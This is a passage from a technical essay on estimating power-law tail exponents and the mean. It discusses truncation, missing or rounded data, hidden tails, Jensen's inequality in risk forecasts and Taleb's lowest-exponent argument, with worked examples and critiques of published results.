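The answer to their first question depends on how many of the n events would have passed the limit. If the expected number is close to zero, the truncation is soft, and sums of the data behave as if there were no limit. If the expected number is large, the truncation is hard, and for large n the sums follow a normal distribution. The same limit can therefore be soft for a short record and hard for a long one. With a true alpha of 1.5 and a limit of 100, one event in 1,000 would pass the limit. A sample of ten events would almost never show any sign of the limit, but a sample of a million would have about 1,000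 events piled up at it.

For the second question, they proved that the Hill estimate converges to the true value as long as k, the number of largest observations used, is much larger than the number of events that the limit affects and much smaller than n. If k is too small, most of the events used are bunched near the limit, so their logarithms are almost equal and the estimate of alpha comes out far too high. The usual advice to look only at the most extreme observations is wrong for hard truncation.

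Nobody knows in advance how many events the limit affects, so Chakrabarty and Samorodnitsky choose k from the data. The analyst counts the observations larger than some fraction of the maximum, say half. Under hard truncation this count is large, because many observations lie near the limit. To get k, the analyst divides the count by n, raises the result to a power between 0 and 1, and multiplies by n. If 10 of 1,000 observations exceed half the maximum, a power of 0.5 gives a k of 100 and a power of 0.8 gives about 25. In theory any such choice works for a large enough sample, but it matters for a real sample, and they suggest trying a range of values.

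They also propose a test for hard truncation. The analyst raises every observation to a power A, larger than any plausible alpha, and divides the sum by the largest term. Under soft truncation a few giant events dominate the sum and the ratio stays small. Under hard truncation many terms are about as large as the largest, and the ratio grows. With a true alpha of 1.5 and an A of 2.5, the test rejects soft truncation at the 5% level when the ratio is above 5.8. For the ten events of the running example the ratio is 1.3, and without the largest event it is 2.2. Losing that event changes the estimate by almost half a unit, but the test does not detect the loss.

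### Missing small events and inexact sizes

Small events go missing more often than large ones, because fewer people notice them or write them down. This leaves too few events just above the threshold, which raises the average logarithm and makes the estimate of alpha too low. If the running example loses its two smallest events, both of size 1.1, the estimate falls from 1.55 to 1.28. With a true alpha of 1.5 and plenty of data, omitting half of the events between 1 and 2 lowers the estimate to 1.18.

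Raising the threshold fixes this problem, but at an alpha of 1.5, raising it from 1 to 2 discards 65% of the events. No threshold can make up for missing large events, because they would lie above it.

Rounding matters when the rounding unit is not small compared with the threshold. Suppose the true alpha is 1.5, the threshold is 1, and the compilers record sizes in whole numbers. If they round down, they record every event between 1 and 2 as 1, which has a logarithm of zero, and the estimate tends to 2.3. If they round to the nearest whole number, it tends to 1.65. A higher threshold helps here too, because a rounding error of half a unit is trivial for an event of size 50.

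The effect of random errors in size depends on whether the power law continues below the threshold. Suppose each recorded size is the true size multiplied by a random factor, typically around 2 or ½. If the power law continues well below the threshold, the exponent is unaffected, because events cross the threshold in both directions and the straight line on logarithmic axes shifts without changing its slope. But if sizes start exactly at 1 and the analyst discards everything recorded as less than 1, some of the smallest events drop out while others look larger than they were. If the true exponent is 1.5, the estimate then tends to 0.97.

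Historical death tolls often come as a range. Taleb's lecture slides, *The Law of Large Numbers in the Real World*, describe a procedure that draws a random value between the lowest and highest published figure for each conflict, estimates alpha, and repeats this many times. Alpha was rather stable, so the choice between low and high figures made little difference. But this only tests errors that are independent from one conflict to the next, so it would miss an error that grows with size, even though such an error would change alpha. For example, if the record understates large events so that a true size of x appears as x^0.9, an event of size 1,000 appears as 501, and a true alpha of 1.5 appears as 1.67.

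### The part of the mean beyond the largest event

Even a complete and accurate record of 100 events provides no direct evidence about events that happen once in 10,000. Under a power law, these rare events make up a substantial part of the mean.

With a threshold of 1, events above a size K average K times the overall mean, and a fraction K^(−alpha) of all events are that large, so their share of the mean is K^(−(alpha − 1)). The largest of n events is typically about as large as the size that one event in n exceeds, which is n^(1/alpha). Putting this in for K gives

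unseen share of the mean = n^(−(alpha − 1)/alpha).

| True alpha | 10 events | 100 events | 1,000 events | 1,000,000 events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 10% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 46% | 22% | 10% | 1% |
| 1.2 | 68% | 46% | 32% | 10% |
| 1.1 | 81% | 66% | 53% | 28% |

Taleb (2020), in *What You See and What You Don't See*, calls this part of the distribution the hidden tail (elsewhere, the invisible tail). He accounts for variation in the largest event from sample to sample, which multiplies the share by a constant slightly below 1. For 100 events, the average unseen share is then 19% at an alpha of 1.5 and 43% at 1.2.

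The next event has a 1/(n + 1) chance of breaking the record under any continuous distribution, whatever its tail, because each of the n + 1 events is equally likely to be the largest. The tail does affect how much record-breaking events add to the mean. For 100 observations from a normal distribution, Taleb puts this unseen part at 0.025 standard deviations, which is harmless because it is only a quarter of the ordinary sampling error of the average.

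The sample average is unbiased despite the unseen share, because the few samples that contain a giant event have averages far too high and balance the rest. But an analyst has only one sample, and in Taleb's simulation with an alpha of 1.25 and 1,000 observations, the sample average fell below the true mean about 80% of the time.

The average also converges slowly. In his book, Taleb calculates how many observations from a one-sided stable distribution are needed for an average as accurate as that of 30 observations from a normal distribution. The number is 737 for an alpha of 1.5 and 1.88 million for an alpha of 1.25.

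### Estimating the mean through the exponent

Taleb's plug-in method calculates the mean from the estimated alpha. The fitted curve extends past the largest observation, so this mean accounts for events larger than any in the sample. In the running example, the true mean is 3, the average of the ten events is 2.33, and the plug-in mean from an estimated alpha of 1.55 is 2.8.

Simulations in Taleb's slides compared the sample average with the plug-in mean on data from a pure power law. The sample average's typical error was twice as large with 1,000 observations and 4.7 times as large with 100,000. The plug-in mean's advantage grows because the error in alpha shrinks as 1/√n, while at an alpha of 1.5 the sample average's error shrinks only as 1/∛n, the same rate as the unseen share.

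The method is less dependable for small samples because the mean is so sensitive to alpha near 1. With a true alpha of 1.5, 7% of ten-event samples give an estimate below 1, which implies no finite mean. Even if those samples are discarded, estimates just above 1 are common enough that the average plug-in mean is still infinite. *How to (Not) Estimate Gini Coefficients for Fat Tailed Variables* (2015), which estimates inequality through alpha in the same way, therefore keeps only estimates above 1 plus a small margin. If the same rule is used for the mean, the average plug-in mean depends on the size of the margin.

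In 2001, Peng proposed an estimator of the mean for data that follow a power law only in the tail. It averages the smaller observations directly and uses the power law only for the largest k. *A Bias-reduced Estimator for the Mean of a Heavy-tailed Distribution* (Brahimi, Meraghni and colleagues, 2012) tests it on 200 simulated samples from one such distribution, the Fréchet, with an alpha of 1.5 and a true mean of 2.68. With 500 observations, Peng's estimates averaged 3.37, which is 26% too high, and the paper's bias-reduced version averaged 3.09. With 3,000 observations, both were too low, at 2.29 and 2.47. Several of the reported root mean squared errors are smaller than the corresponding bias, which is impossible, so these figures are only a rough guide. They suggest that the mean remains hard to estimate even with hundreds of observations.

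The plug-in mean does not make up for lost data either. If the largest of the ten events is missing, the estimated alpha of 2.03 implies a mean of 1.97, barely better than the 1.77 from averaging the other nine. The fitted curve allows for events that have not happened yet, but events that happened and left no record bias the curve itself.

The correction can be large when the record is reasonably complete. For wars, *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) reports a mean from the tail fit that is almost three times the sample mean at low thresholds.

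### Top shares

The top 1%'s share of the total, a common measure of inequality, has a related problem. In a power law, the true share of the top fraction q is q^((alpha − 1)/alpha). This is the formula for the unseen share with q in place of 1/n, so the 66% in the table for 100 events and an alpha of 1.1 is also the true share of the top 1%.

Taleb and Douady (2014), in *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions*, simulated this case. The average measured share was 41% in samples of 1,000, rising to only 58% in samples of a million and 61% in samples of 100 million. They also proved that the expected sample share is always below the true one, whereas the sample average is unbiased. An unusually large event can raise the average without limit but can't raise the share above 100%, so samples that overestimate the share don't fully offset those that underestimate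 it.

Measured inequality therefore rises as the data set grows, even if the distribution stays the same. Merging several countries into one data set has the same effect. The bias becomes weak as alpha approaches 2. Taleb and Douady recommend estimating alpha and the scale of the distribution first and computing the share from them, though they note that this method also converges very slowly when alpha is close to 1.

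### Events that would have left no observers

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that records of asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and similar hazards cannot include fatal events, because nobody would be here to study them. In their example, a catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening in a given period and people survive it 10% of the time. Only one in 11 histories with survivors contains the catastrophe, so they conclude that the record understates the risk by a factor of 5.5. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* accepts the problem and derives an upper limit on the rate of cosmic catastrophes that is meant to avoid it. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that long survival is evidence that such events are rare, and that this cancels the effect. If k eruptions occurred in n periods and none was fatal, the probability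 of that history is proportional to P^k × (1 − P)^(n − k) × Q^k, where P is the chance of an eruption and Q the chance of surviving one. The factor Q^k does not involve P, so the best estimate of P is still k/n. The same is true of the tail exponent, alpha, because the chance of surviving an event of a given size does not depend on alpha and drops out of the likelihood. A correction is needed only if the analyst takes survival as given and does not treat it as evidence, and Thomas's case against doing so is convincing. Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, defends the original argument, but estimates that in most plausible cases the effect shortens the Earth's habitable future by only one or two orders of magnitude, leaving at least millions of years.

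## How an error in the exponent becomes an error in the risk

An estimate of alpha from ten events can easily be 0.3 too high or 0.3 too low. An estimate that is 0.3 too low raises the forecast mean, and the forecast chance of an extreme event, by more than an estimate that is 0.3 too high lowers them.

### Why errors in the two directions do not cancel

Suppose the threshold is 1 and alpha is equally likely to be 1.2 or 1.8, so its average is 1.5. The table compares the average of the forecasts at 1.2 and 1.8 with the plug-in forecast at 1.5.

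| Quantity | Alpha 1.2 | Alpha 1.8 | Average of the two | Plug-in at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean size | 6 | 2.25 | 4.1 | 3 |
| Chance of exceeding 10, per 100 events | 6.3 | 1.6 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Chance of exceeding 1,000, per 100,000 events | 25 | 0.4 | 12.8 | 3.2 |
| Chance of exceeding 1,000,000, per billion events | 63 | 0.02 | 32 | 1 |

At a size of 10 the average is only about 1.25 times the plug-in figure, but at 1,000 it is about four times as large. Lowering alpha by 0.3 multiplies the chance of exceeding x by x^0.3, and raising it by 0.3 divides the chance by the same factor. At 1,000 that factor is 7.9, so one exponent gives 7.9 times the plug-in figure and the other gives 0.13 times, which averages 4.0. For an error of d in either direction, the average forecast divided by the plug-in forecast is

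(x^d + x^(−d)) / 2.

This is always above 1 beyond the threshold. When d × ln(x) is well below 1, it is close to 1 + (d × ln x)²/2, so halving the uncertainty in alpha removes about three-quarters of the excess over 1. Much further out, it is roughly half of x^d.

A curve is convex if it bends upwards. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function over several inputs is at least as large as the function at the average input. The exceedance probability x^(−alpha) is convex in alpha at every size beyond the threshold, and the mean, alpha/(alpha − 1), is convex for alpha above 1. The mean bends most sharply near 1, since its second derivative is 2/(alpha − 1)³, which is 16 at an alpha of 1.5 and 0.25 at an alpha of 3. Averaging the mean over alphas of 1.2 and 1.8 gives a result 38% higher than the mean at 1.5, while averaging it over 2.7 and 3.3 gives a result less than 1%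 higher than the mean at 3.

Large events also change the odds between the two exponents. Once an event has exceeded 1,000, the odds that alpha is 1.2 are 63 to 1. The average size of events above 1,000 is therefore about 5,900, close to the 6,000 that an alpha of 1.2 implies and nearly twice the plug-in figure of 3,000. (Further out still, the lower exponent takes over completely, which is the basis of the argument for using the lowest possible exponent.)

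How to interpret the averaged mean of 4.1 depends on whether alpha varies from one event to the next. If it does, the average over a long record of events will eventually approach 4.1. If alpha is fixed but unknown, the long-run average will be either 6 or 2.25, and 4.1 is only the expected value before we know which.

### Taleb's results on uncertain exponents

Taleb's 2016 paper gives a general version in which alpha is random, with a fixed average and every possible value above 1. The mean of X is then at least as high as it would be if alpha always equalled its average. The same holds for the p-th moment if every value of alpha is above p, and for the average size of events beyond a very high threshold. For an exact power law, the proof applies Jensen's inequality to alpha/(alpha − p). For tails that only approach a power law, the result rests on approximations.

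Both conditions are necessary. If alpha is 1.5 or 2.5 with equal chance, the mean is 2.33, which is lower than the mean of 3 at a constant 1.5. This comparison doesn't meet the first condition, because the average exponent is 2 rather than 1.5. Uncertainty raises the forecast only relative to the forecast at the average exponent.

The other condition can easily fail. A uniform distribution with the same average (1.5) and standard deviation (0.3) as the two-value example runs from 0.98 to 2.02, and the small part below 1 is enough to make the mean infinite.

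Taleb works out two cases in which alpha stays above 1. In one, alpha − 1 has a lognormal distribution, and the mean is

1 + e^(sigma²) / (average alpha − 1),

where sigma is the standard deviation of ln(alpha − 1). With an average alpha of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, this is 3.72. The paper also prints a formula for a lower limit other than 1, but that version is wrong. With a limit of 1.2, an average of 1.5 and no uncertainty at all, it gives a mean of 4.33 when the answer should be 3.

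In the other case, alpha − 1 has a gamma distribution with average m and standard deviation s, and the mean is 1 + m/(m² − s²). With the same average and standard deviation as before, the mean is 4.125, exactly what it is when alpha is equally likely to be 1.2 or 1.8.

The gap between 3.72 and 4.125 is modest, but it widens quickly as the uncertainty grows. With a standard deviation of 0.47, the typical error for ten events, the mean is 4.8 in the lognormal case and 21 in the gamma case. The gamma distribution puts much more probability on exponents barely above 1. Ten events provide almost no evidence about how much probability belongs there, so the direction of the effect is far more reliable than its size.

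Taleb applies the result to historical violence, where the records are poor. He concludes that uncertainty about alpha makes the true mean more likely to be higher than lower. That follows if the errors in the records scatter estimates of alpha around the right value. It doesn't follow for errors that shift the estimates, and missing small wars would make alpha too low and the estimated mean too high. (Deaths also have an upper limit, which needs separate treatment.)

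### When the heavy tail is on the side of losses

For a quantity whose extreme values are negative, uncertainty about alpha lowers the mean. If losses follow the two-value example and are recorded as negative numbers, the mean falls from −3 to −4.1.

Uncertainty about alpha can turn a profitable contract into an unprofitable one. Suppose an insurer collects 4 for each event and pays out the event's full size. If alpha is known to be 1.5, the expected profit is 4 − 3 = 1 per event. If alpha is equally likely to be 1.2 or 1.8, the insurer expects to lose 0.125 per event.

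When both tails are heavy and share the same exponent, the effect has the sign of the heavier tail and disappears if they are equally heavy. Summing many events does not remove it, because the average of many events has the same expected value as a single event. Taleb shows that this remains true in the limit, where the sums follow a Lévy-stable distribution.

### Uncertainty about alpha and scatter in the estimate

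So far we have averaged over possible true values of alpha. We can also fix the true alpha and ask how the plug-in forecast behaves as the sample varies. Taleb (2012), in *How We Tend To Overestimate Powerlaw Tail Exponents*, does not separate these two questions. He averages the density of X over a distribution of alpha and compares the result with the density at the average alpha. He then concludes that anyone estimating the exponent from samples is likely to make the tail too thin, and cites Weron's simulations of stable data in support. But Weron's estimates were too high because the power law began so far out in the tail, not because of Jensen's inequality.

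*Parameter Uncertainty in Exponential Family Tail Estimation* (Landsman and Tsanakas, 2012) gives an exact formula for the average plug-in probability over repeated samples from a power law with a known threshold. The formula includes a Bessel function, which software can evaluate. The table applies the formula to samples of ten events with a true alpha of 1.5. The median column is calculated from the median estimate of alpha, 1.55.

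| Size exceeded | True chance, per 100,000 events | Median plug-in estimate | Average plug-in estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,162 | 2,810 | 3,850 |
| 100 | 100 | 79 | 277 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 28 |

The plug-in estimate is too low whenever the estimated alpha is too high, which happens in 54% of samples. For a size of 1,000, the median estimate is about 30% below the true chance, but the average is almost nine times the true chance. About 31% of samples give an estimate less than a tenth of the true chance, and about 18% give one more than ten times the true chance. These large overestimates account for roughly 86% of the average.

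The upward bias in alpha lowers the average plug-in probability, and convexity raises it. The bias has the larger effect for sizes up to about 3.6 times the threshold, where the average is slightly too low. Beyond that, convexity has the larger effect, and the average is too high by a margin that grows with the size of the event and shrinks with the number of events in the sample. With 20 events and a true chance of 1%, Landsman and Tsanakas find an average excess of 28%.

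The claim that small samples underestimate the tail therefore has to specify what is underestimated. In this example, the estimated exponent is too high on average, which implies too thin a tail, and slightly more than half of samples underestimate the chance of exceeding 1,000. However, the average estimate of that chance is not too low.

Averaging over uncertainty about the true alpha gives a different comparison. Shen, González-Arévalo and Pericchi (2023), in *Comparison Between Bayesian and Frequentist Tail Probability Estimates*, compare the plug-in forecast with a Bayesian one, which averages over all parameter values according to their plausibility given the data. They work through the exponential distribution, which is the power law after taking logarithms. With a standard prior that favours no particular scale, their formula for the averaged chance becomes

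(1 + ln(x)/S)^(−n),

where S is again the sum of the logarithms. If ten events give an estimated alpha of 1.5, the averaged chance of exceeding 1,000 is 82 in 100,000, against a plug-in figure of 3.2. Under this prior, the plausible values of alpha average exactly n/S, the maximum-likelihood estimate, so Jensen's inequality applies directly and the averaged forecast is higher at every size.

Shen and colleagues' examples are sound, but their proof for distributions in general has a gap. They show that two forecasts become arbitrarily close as the size grows, then add a margin from Jensen's inequality that they treat as fixed, although it also shrinks to zero.

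The plug-in forecast can be 26 times lower than the averaged forecast for one sample and still be nine times too high on average across samples. The first figure comes from a Bayesian calculation that fixes the estimate and averages over possible values of the true alpha, while the second comes from fixing the true alpha and averaging over the estimates from repeated samples. Averaging raises the result in both cases because the forecast is a convex function of the exponent.

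Shen and colleagues were motivated by a storm in Venezuela in December 1999 that dropped about 410 mm of rain in a day and killed an estimated 30,000 people. From earlier records, the plug-in forecast with a flexible extreme value model put the return period of that much rain at 4,280 years, and the Bayesian forecast put it at 660 years. The Bayesian forecast makes the disaster less surprising, but researchers chose to study this storm because it happened, so it is weak evidence that the Bayesian forecast is better in general.

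### Removing the bias from the wrong quantity

Removing the bias from the estimated exponent doesn't remove it from the estimated risk. For ten events, the unbiased estimate of alpha, (n − 1)/S, is a tenth lower than n/S. If the true alpha is 1.5, using the unbiased estimate raises the average plug-in estimate of the chance of exceeding 1,000 from 28 to 54 in 100,000, and the median from 2.2 to 6.5.

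One estimate of the probability itself is unbiased, meaning that it is exactly right on average. It is (1 − ln(x)/S)^(n − 1), or zero if ln(x) is larger than S. For the ten events of the running example, S is 6.44 and ln(1,000) is 6.91, so the estimated chance of exceeding 1,000 is zero. With a true alpha of 1.5, about 59% of samples of ten give zero. The other estimates are high enough on average to balance the zeros, but this makes the method useless for anyone with a single sample.

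Landsman and Tsanakas propose a milder correction, which subtracts only the leading part of the bias. They also find that averaging the forecast over simulated estimates, as actuaries commonly do to allow for parameter uncertainty, gives roughly twice the bias of the plug-in forecast.

### Bank capital and flood defences

Safety limits behave in a similar way. With a true alpha of 1.5, one event in a thousand exceeds 100. By another formula from Landsman and Tsanakas, the average plug-in estimate of that limit from ten events is

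[1 − ln(1,000)/(n × alpha)]^(−n) = 479,

although the median is only 86. For a limit that fewer than one event in about 3.3 million should exceed, the average plug-in limit is infinite.

Banks face the same problem when they estimate operational risk capital, the reserve against losses from events such as fraud or system failures. Regulators set it at the annual loss that a bank is expected to exceed once in a thousand years. *Estimating Operational Risk Capital with Greater Accuracy, Precision, and Robustness* (Opdyke, 2014) gives an example in which the true requirement was $391 million. Estimates from 1,000 simulated samples averaged $640 million, with a standard deviation of more than $834 million.

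In Opdyke's simulations, the upward bias was larger for heavier tails, smaller samples and more extreme percentiles. For a generalized Pareto distribution with an alpha of about 1.05, the average estimate was 109% too high with around 150 losses and 18% too high with around 1,000. For a moderately heavy-tailed lognormal, it was 6% and 1.5% too high at the same sample sizes. There was no upward bias for a normal distribution, whose percentiles are a linear function of its parameters.

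Opdyke concludes that the standard method overstates capital, and proposes scaling the estimates down by an amount based on how strongly convexity inflates them. But he notes that the median estimate is about right, and with small samples, scaling down can make the median too low. In the ten-event example, dividing every plug-in limit by 4.8 would make the average limit correct but lower the median limit from 86 to 18. About 13 events in a thousand would exceed a limit of 18, where the analyst intended one. Opdyke's samples are far larger, so his correction is smaller. Even without scaling down, events exceed plug-in limits more often than intended, as Gerrard and Tsanakas prove and simulations in *Bayesian Estimation of Extreme Quantiles and the Exceedance Distribution for Paretian Tails* (2025) confirm.

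American flood engineers had the same argument over the "expected probability" estimator, which raises the estimated chance of a flood to allow for uncertain parameters. Stedinger (1997), in *Expected Probability and Annual Damage Estimators*, writes that this estimator and the traditional one both have solid theoretical grounds but address different concerns. He also recounts that a 1995 National Research Council report recommended against using the expected probability estimator for annual damage because it generally has a large upward bias.

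Landsman and Tsanakas suggest that the choice should depend on the use. An upward bias may be welcome in an insurer's solvency capital, because holding too little is much worse than holding too much. It is harder to justify in the price of reinsurance, where the buyer pays for the bias.

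## The argument for the lowest possible exponent

If alpha is equally likely to be 1.2 or 1.8, the lower value accounts for nearly all the chance of a very large event. Taleb's 2012 paper generalizes this, showing that the far tail follows the lowest possible exponent, however unlikely that exponent is. The proof is sound, but it describes the slope of the tail at sizes that events may never reach, and some of the conclusions he draws from it don't follow.

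### The proof

Taleb starts with a list of possible exponents, each with a weight, where the weights add up to 1. They can come from past samples or from prior judgement. Averaging the distributions with these weights gives a mixture. With x_min = 1,

P(X > x) = w_1 × x^(−alpha_1) + w_2 × x^(−alpha_2) + ... + w_m × x^(−alpha_m).

Let a be the lowest exponent on the list and w its weight. Taking out the factor x^(−a) gives

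P(X > x) = x^(−a) × [w + sum of w_j × x^(−(alpha_j − a)) over the other exponents].

Every other exponent is larger than a, so each term in the sum shrinks to zero as x grows, and the bracket tends to w. For large x, the chance is therefore approximately w × x^(−a), a power law with the lowest exponent. Reducing w from 50% to 0.1% changes the constant in front but not the exponent.

Taleb expresses this in terms of densities, multiplying the mixture's density by x^(a + 1) and finding that the product tends to a constant K. In the copy on his website, he adds that K is strictly positive. He doesn't work out its value, which is w × a × x_min^a. The weight w therefore affects K but not the exponent.

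The result holds well beyond pure power laws. Haxholli and Lorenzi (2023), in *On Tail Decay Rate Estimation of Loss Function Distributions*, study the prediction errors of statistical models, where each set of training data produces its own distribution of errors. They prove the known theorem that a mixture of finitely many distributions has the largest shape parameter (xi) among its components if at least one is positive, even when the other components have thin tails.

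Whether a mixture combines power laws with different exponents or normal distributions with different standard deviations, its probabilities are a weighted average, and the most spread-out component governs the far tail. Taleb's contrast between the two cases, in which he describes the result for normal distributions as a weighted average of the probabilities, is therefore misleading.

### Taleb's conclusions

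Taleb draws four implications:

1. An exponent estimated from a sample is likely to make the tail look too thin.
2. The higher the variance of the estimate, the lower the true exponent.
3. The exponent of the far tail is the lowest possible one, which "does not even require estimation".
4. If a quantity might be unbounded and might follow a power law, then it does follow one, with the lowest exponent.

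His advice, which he calls clipping the exposure, is to stop relying on the calculation and change the payoffs so that an extreme event can do only limited damage.

The first implication rests partly on Weron's simulations of stable data, which are unrelated to the limit. The other three depend on how one interprets the limit.

### The slope of the tail and its height

Suppose alpha is 1 with weight 5% and 2 with weight 95%, so the average exponent is 1.95. The table compares forecasts from the mixture with forecasts that use only the average or only the lowest exponent.

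| Size exceeded | Mixture, per 100,000 events | Average exponent (1.95) | Lowest exponent (1) | Single exponent that matches the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,450 | 1,122 | 10,000 | 1.84 |
| 1,000 | 5.1 | 0.14 | 100 | 1.43 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005 | 0.0000002 | 0.1 | 1.22 |

At 1,000, the average exponent understates the chance by a factor of 36, and the lowest exponent overstates it by a factor of 20. Both are bad forecasts, but the average exponent's error grows without limit further out, reaching a factor of about 25,000 at a million. The lowest exponent never overstates the chance by more than a factor of 1/w, which is 20 here. This limit is the best argument for using the lowest exponent to be safe, but a poor argument for using it as a forecast, since a weight of 0.1% on that exponent would allow an overstatement of up to 1,000 times.

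Taleb graphs the mixture and the lowest-exponent curve and remarks that they converge, but on logarithmic axes they become parallel. The lowest-exponent curve stays higher by a factor of 1/w, where w is the weight on the lowest exponent. He also gives the eventual gap between the mixture and the plug-in forecast as the density at the lowest exponent minus the density at the average one, but the first density should be multiplied by w.

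The last column of the table gives the exponent that an analyst would need in a single power law to get the right chance. Far enough out, it is about

a + ln(1/w) / ln(x).

The mixture's effective exponent approaches the lowest exponent, but the gap shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln(x). If the lowest exponent has a weight of 5%, the effective exponent comes within 0.1 of it at about 10^13 times the threshold. Few quantities could ever be that large, and a cap, such as the world's population, may come first. Taleb acknowledges in his 2016 paper that convergence to the lower bound "may be quite slow".

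For moderate extremes, the right exponent lies between the average and the lowest. In his 2020 book, Taleb writes that an estimated exponent of around 1.5 would give similar top shares to a value much closer to 1. For example, in the mixture where 1.2 and 1.8 are equally likely, the largest 1% of events make up 39% of the total, compared with 22% at a constant 1.5. A constant exponent of 1.26 would also give 39%. That is much closer to 1 than the average is, though still above the lowest exponent of 1.2.

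### The size at which the lower exponent takes over

With two exponents, the lower one starts to dominate where the two terms of the mixture are equal. If w is the weight of the lower exponent, this happens at

x = ((1 − w)/w)^(1/(difference between the exponents)).

With a weight of 5% on an exponent of 1 and 95% on an exponent of 2, the crossover is at 19 times the threshold, and about one event in 190 is larger than that. With the same weights on exponents of 1.2 and 1.8, the crossover is at 135 times the threshold.

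For exponents of 1.4 and 1.6, the crossover is at 19^5, or about 2.5 million times the threshold, and only one event in nine billion is that large. Below the crossover, most of the chance of exceeding a given size comes from the higher exponent, so the lowest-exponent rule is correct in the limit but matters little for any event likely to occur. If the two weights are equal, the crossover is at the threshold itself, so the lower exponent contributes more than half of the chance at every larger size.

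The mixture's slope, or local exponent, changes with event size. It is the average of the possible exponents, weighted by how likely each is to have produced an event that large. If the possible exponents are 1 and 2, the local exponent is 1.95 at the threshold, 1.5 at the crossover and 1.02 at 1,000. If they are 1.4 and 1.6, it falls only from 1.59 at the threshold to 1.57 at 1,000.

### What counts as possible

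Even if the far exponent needs no estimation, the analyst still has to decide which exponents are possible. In the running example, ten events above a threshold of 1 give an estimated exponent of 1.5. Suppose that before seeing the data the analyst considers exponents of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 equally likely. After the ten events, Bayes' rule gives them probabilities of 0.6%, 23%, 47% and 30% respectively.

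Under the mixture, the chance of exceeding 1,000 is then 44 in 100,000. The plug-in forecast, which uses an exponent of 1.5, is 3.2 in 100,000. The lowest-exponent forecast is 3,162 in 100,000, about 72 times the mixture forecast.

Now suppose a colleague insists that an exponent of 0.25 is possible too, and the analyst adds it with the same starting weight. The ten events reduce its weight to about 0.003%. The lowest-exponent forecast rises from 3,162 to 17,783 in 100,000, while the mixture barely moves, from 44.0 to 44.6. The new exponent would take over from 0.5 only at sizes above about 1.4 billion. A forecaster who uses the lowest exponent alone throws away what the data say about how plausible it is. The answer then depends almost entirely on where the list stops, and ten events can't settle that. (Arguments about finite averages and physical limits may supply a floor.)

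The mixture can also have a heavier tail than any of its components. Haxholli and Lorenzi give an example that mixes exponential distributions, which are all thin-tailed, with rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. The chance of exceeding x is then (1 − e^(−x))/x, which for large x is a power law with an exponent of 1. Some of the components have such large scales that there is no single size beyond which all the tails fall quickly. Their theorem for infinite families includes a condition that excludes such cases. An analyst who is unsure of the scale as well as the exponent therefore can't assume that the lowest exponent on the list is a safe bound.

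### One unknown exponent or several real ones

As with the mean, the meaning of the mixture depends on whether alpha varies between events. If alpha switches between 1 and 2, each event has a 5% chance of an exponent of 1 and a 95% chance of an exponent of 2. If alpha is fixed, these percentages only describe our uncertainty about its value.

In both worlds, the next event has the same chance of exceeding 1,000, about 5 in 100,000, so someone deciding about that event alone can use the mixture without knowing which world it is. But among 100,000 events, the switching world would produce around five larger than 1,000, while the world with one unknown exponent has a 5% chance of producing about 100 of them and a 95% chance of producing probably none.

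The two cases also differ in how much we can learn from a single giant event. If the exponent is fixed and the next event exceeds 1,000, the exponent is almost certainly 1, and the chance that the event after it also exceeds 1,000 rises to 98 in 100,000. If each event's exponent is drawn afresh, that chance stays at 5 in 100,000.

Taleb describes the uncertainty in his paper as "fundamentally epistemic", meaning that it comes from our lack of knowledge. This implies that the process has one fixed exponent, which in this example is 2 with 95% probability. Our uncertainty about it makes the forecast heavier-tailed but doesn't change the process.

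This undermines the second implication, that a higher estimation variance means a lower true exponent. An estimate from ten events varies far more than one from 1,000 events of the same process, but the true exponent is the same. Across processes with the same sample size, a higher variance goes with a higher exponent, because the standard deviation of the usual estimate is proportional to alpha. With ten events, it is 0.39 for a true alpha of 1 and 1.18 for a true alpha of 3. However, for a given average exponent, more uncertainty does make the far tail of the forecast heavier.

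The fourth implication needs the same correction. Suppose an analyst gives a weight of 0.1% to a power law with alpha 1.5 and 99.9% to a thin-tailed exponential distribution, both starting at 1 with a mean of 3. For values above about 24, the power law supplies most of the forecast probability of exceeding them. Even a small chance of a power law therefore matters for extreme events. But the forecast chance of exceeding 1,000 is about 3 in 100 million, a thousandth of what it would be if the quantity were certain to follow the power law. Taleb's "then it is powerlaw distributed" correctly describes the shape of the forecast's tail, but it doesn't show that the quantity itself follows a power law.

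### Limiting the exposure

The practical advice is sounder than the rule behind it. Suppose an insurer pays out the size of each event, and alpha has a 5% probability of being 1 and a 95% probability of being 2. The expected payout is infinite, but plugging in the average alpha of 1.95 gives a forecast of only 2.05.

If the contract limits the payout to 100 per event, the expected payout is 2.17 and the plug-in forecast is 2.04, so the gap is 6% instead of infinite. With a limit of 1,000, they are 2.29 and 2.05, a gap of 12%. With either limit, the insurer doesn't need to know the exponent precisely or decide whether its lowest possible value is 1 or 0.8.

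When the payout is limited to 100, though, the policyholder still bears any loss above that, and for wars or epidemics there may be nobody who can set a limit. Anyone who has to plan for the whole loss still needs a forecast of the tail.

### Growth models in which the states are real

Some power laws come from processes that do switch between states, and economists have worked out what exponent results. Beare and Toda (2019), in *Geometrically stopped Markovian random growth processes and Pareto tails*, study units such as cities, firms or fortunes that grow by a random percentage in each period and have some chance of ceasing to exist. The sizes at the time of stopping then have a power-law tail. If growth in one period is independent of growth in the next, the exponent is the positive solution of

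(1 − p) × E[e^(alpha × X)] = 1,

where p is the chance of stopping in each period and X is the growth in the logarithm of size. For steady growth at a rate mu and a death rate eta, defined by 1 − p = e^(−eta), the solution is alpha = eta/mu. Faster growth or longer lives give a heavier tail.

Beare and Toda let the growth rate depend on a hidden state that follows a Markov chain, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. The left side of the equation becomes the largest eigenvalue of a matrix. Each entry is the product of the chance of moving from one state to another, the chance of surviving that move, and the average of e^(alpha × X) for that move.

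In their example, units grow by 3% a period in one state and by 1% in the other. The death rate is 0.04, so units live for about 25 periods on average. A unit would have an exponent of 4/3 if it stayed in the fast state for life and 4 if it stayed in the slow state. The table gives the solutions to their equation for different degrees of persistence.

| Chance of staying in the same state each period | Average stay | Tail exponent |
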